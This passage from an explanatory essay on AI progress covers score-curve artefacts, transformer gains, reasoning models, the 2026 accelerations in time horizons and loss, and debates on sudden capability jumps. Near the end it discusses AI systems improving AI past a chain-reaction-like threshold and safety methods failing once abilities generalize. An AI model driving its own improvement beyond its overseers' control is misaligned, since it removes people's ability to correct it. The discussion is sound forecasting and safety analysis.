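Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation but thought it incomplete, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where there is no chain of steps to get right. Later work partly supports them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on several tests, models of different sizes scored no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The pattern remained with a graded score.

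Averaging can also make an abrupt change look smooth. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers many times from different random starting weights, on tasks such as counting beyond the lengths seen in training. At some sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. Suppose every run scores either 10% or 90%, and the share of successful runs rises gradually from none to all as networks get larger. The average score then rises gradually from 10% to 90%, although no network scores anywhere in between.

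The later studies show that the shape of a score curve isn't enough to establish whether a new mechanism has appeared. A sharp rise may come from steady improvement in one skill, while a smooth rise may be an average over networks that either have a mechanism or lack it. To distinguish these cases, researchers need graded scores, repeated training runs and, ideally, a look at the network's internal workings.

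### From recurrent networks to transformers

The switch from recurrent networks to transformers is the clearest change of architecture in recent language models. One way to measure its value is by how much more compute a recurrent network would need to match a transformer. If it needs ten times the compute to predict text equally well, the transformer's *compute-equivalent gain* is 10.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates the gain from the transformer at 7.2-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7, and the total gain from better algorithms over nine years at roughly 20,000-fold. Because gains multiply, we compare their logarithms, and log 7.2 is about 20% of log 20,000. On this estimate, the transformer was worth nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Progress did not clearly slow after its release, as it might have if the transformer had been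 a one-time gain.

Expressing the gain as a single number assumes that it is the same at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption, first by removing individual innovations from small models to see how much each had contributed. These experiments and estimates from other research together accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold, far short of the earlier figure.

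They then trained three designs at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the leading recurrent design before transformers. The modern transformer's advantage over the retro one grew little with scale, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because the LSTM's loss fell more slowly as compute increased.

Suppose two designs do equally well at some small amount of compute, and beyond that point the new design's loss falls 25% faster on a logarithmic scale.

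| Compute given to the new design, relative to the starting point | Compute the old design needs to match it, relative to the new design |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time as much |
| 10,000 | 10 times |
| 100 million | 100 times |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 times |

A researcher who compared the designs at the starting point would find no difference between them. The new design brings no one-off rise in capability, but a steeper improvement with compute rather than with time, so the difference would appear in the historical record only as companies spent more on compute.

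Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest models of 2023 and accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. Nobody trained an LSTM at that scale, so the figure depends on the trend continuing. An advantage can also grow with scale without a new mechanism. Gundlach and colleagues analysed a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data, which becomes more valuable at larger scales but adds no part to the model.

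Where the improvement occurs is better evidence that the mechanism matters. In a 2020 OpenAI study of scaling, LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did. But LSTMs stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while transformers kept improving with more. We would expect this if the advantage comes from attention, which can look up a distant word directly.

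The switch to transformers also removed the step-by-step updating that let simple recurrent networks solve parity where transformers failed. On ordinary text, looking up distant words evidently helps more than this kind of updating. The overall trend therefore reflects the net effect of gaining one mechanism and losing another.

### Separating the design from compute and data

Models released in different years usually differ in design, compute and data at once. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated out the effect of data by training small models with different combinations of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed amount of compute, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent.

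The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a transformer, so the experiment excludes the biggest design change, the switch to transformers. Its models were also small, and Patel and Han think large models may benefit less from carefully selected data.

They warn against concluding that model research mattered little. In their view, it mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable, because it kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. The transformer also made more compute usable, since it trains much faster than older recurrent networks. So part of the growth in compute resulted from the change in design. Holding compute fixed isolates the design's direct effect but leaves out this indirect one.

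A comparison can sometimes rule out extra compute as the cause of a jump in capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. The programmer Simon Willison reports that it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default harness, the software that runs a model through the test, and 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The model's weights were the same in both runs, and the 37-point gain came from better memory outside the model.

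### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem in a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever the model did on rewarded attempts, such as those that reached the right answer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a break at this point in four measures of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The *time horizon*, measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would need. The other two measures are an index of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems.

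Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a straight line, a line with a bend and several accelerating curves. It then tested how well each predicted the following six months. For three of the measures, the best choice overall was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not prove a break at a particular moment.

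WeirdML showed no acceleration. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not trained them for these conditions. There was also only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, which may be too little to reveal a break.

Epoch AI does not credit the whole acceleration to reasoning. Developers began to use more RL and more compute per answer at about the same time. The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where RL is easiest to apply because a computer can check the answers.

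*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Better text prediction therefore can't explain the 22-point gain, much of which came from reinforcement learning.

The gain also did not require a new kind of computation, because GPT-4o could already use chain of thought. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised a GPT-3 model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79% by asking it to think step by step. The break in the broader measures came about two years later, when developers trained models to use chain of thought well.

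The industry trend also hides when each company sped up. In a 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist breaks the ECI down by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. The two doublings did not make the industry four times as fast, because each company sped up once and they took turns in the lead.

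### The acceleration of 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth in a year. Earlier in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had calculated the same rate, up from about threefold before 2024. The essay predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

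Time horizons can grow exponentially without any new mechanism, because the horizon roughly doubles each time the error rate per step halves. In the example of the multi-step task, a model with a 10% error rate per step has an even chance of completing about 7 steps. At a 5% error rate this rises to about 14 steps, and at 2.5% to about 27.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. So extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between early 2023 and late 2024. The unevenness would therefore have made progress before reasoning models look faster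 than it was, so it can't explain the acceleration since.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

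A second acceleration appeared in pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well 13 of the company's models, before any RL, predict a fixed sample of its own code. The measure is *perplexity*, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

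Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of these perplexity figures. The logarithm fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and by 14% a year after it. The ratio of the two rates depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

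Nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused this. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes an explanation that doesn't require a breakthrough. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply all the delayed improvements and use the compute that had built up.

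The earlier data fit this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also says the curve may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though the sample of code was small.

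Anthropic published a loss curve in December. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss probably also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different text, so the figures themselves can't be compared.

A real break in loss can occur without a break in capability scores, and vice versa. According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Reasoning models, by contrast, raised capability scores but left loss almost unchanged. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens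 when answering, and that improvements in this can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's capability index has nearly doubled in speed, probably in large part because of AI. METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

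Nostalgebraist suggests that the change at Anthropic may simply be the speed-up from large-scale RL, arriving a year after OpenAI's. The benchmark trend fits both this explanation and AI assistance. Their predictions differ because a switch to a new training method happens once, while AI assistance could keep growing as models improve.

### Arguments about future jumps

One way to estimate the chance of a large jump is to count past jumps in other technologies. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, searched for such jumps and measured each in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and suddenly rose by 200, that would be a jump of 100 years. By 2020 the project had found ten events with a clear jump of more than 100 years, along with dozens of smaller or less certain ones.

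Some of the ten involved a new mechanism. The first nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive, a jump equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. Others did not, including the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was mainly a much larger ship than anyone had built before. Some important changes of design brought no such jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the boom in deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of the trend. The project looked for jumps where people suspected them, so its cases are not a random sample of technologies, but they do suggest that jumps of this size are possible and uncommon.

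Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the economy, someone will probably build one that does the same things slightly worse. If that weaker system is useful, companies will already be investing heavily in it, and they will find most of the easy improvements before the stronger version arrives. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

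Human evolution seems to be a counterexample, since people do far more with technology than chimpanzees do, although human brains are only about three times as large. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so when that ability became useful, it had a lot of room to improve quickly. AI developers, by contrast, are already trying to make their systems useful.

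Google DeepMind bases part of its safety plan on a similar assumption, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call "approximate continuity" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect no large jumps in general capabilities as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually. Developers could then test safety methods on each generation of models and plan for the next few steps, without preparing for arbitrarily powerful systems straight away.

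The assumption does not limit how fast progress can be. If AI automates research, the inputs may grow so fast that people have little time to react. OpenAI's loss curve may be a mild example. If gw is right, the curve bends sharply when plotted against time because two years of improvements arrived together, but it might look much smoother when plotted against the research and compute behind it.

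Gradual progress in capabilities can also have sudden effects when a task has a threshold. Suppose a company will hand over a thirty-step job only when an AI system completes it at least 40% of the time. In the earlier table, the system's success rate rises from 21% to 47% as its error rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%. The company's decision changes all at once, even though the error rate fell steadily. The assumption also concerns general capabilities, so a particular ability could still appear abruptly.

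Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, expects a sharper break. One of his comparisons is with a nuclear chain reaction. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, a single fission leads to 1/(1 − k) fissions in total.

| k | Total fissions started by one |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

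In a nuclear chain reaction, a small increase in k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, can turn a reaction that dies out into one that sustains itself. Yudkowsky thinks that AI systems able to improve AI could cross a similar threshold. Christiano's argument for gradual progress still partly applies, because the total number of fissions that follow from each initial one grows noticeably before k reaches 1. How much warning this gives depends on how quickly k is rising and whether anyone is measuring it.

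Yudkowsky also doubts that smooth curves help much in predicting abilities. When OpenAI published its loss figures, he commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Loss may fall steadily while important abilities appear unexpectedly. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that an AI system's abilities might at some point start to generalize across many fields at once, and that methods that had kept weaker systems safe might then fail.

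In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to understand future AI, made the argument closest to Sloman's idea of a missing mechanism. Byrnes expects a more brain-like design, which nobody has yet worked out, to replace today's language models. He thinks it may take little further research to get from the first version that impresses anyone to one that far surpasses people. Companies would have had no reason to invest heavily in the weaker versions, so the gradual improvement that Christiano describes would not have happened.

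Attention and chain of thought both had weak early versions that researchers used and improved in public, which fits Christiano's picture. But both improved systems that people already valued. Byrnes's argument is about a design that starts outside the main line of development, where its early versions might get as little notice as neural networks did for much of the twentieth century. Those networks needed decades of research and vastly more compute to become powerful. Byrnes thinks a new design could improve much faster because the compute and many of the tools already exist.
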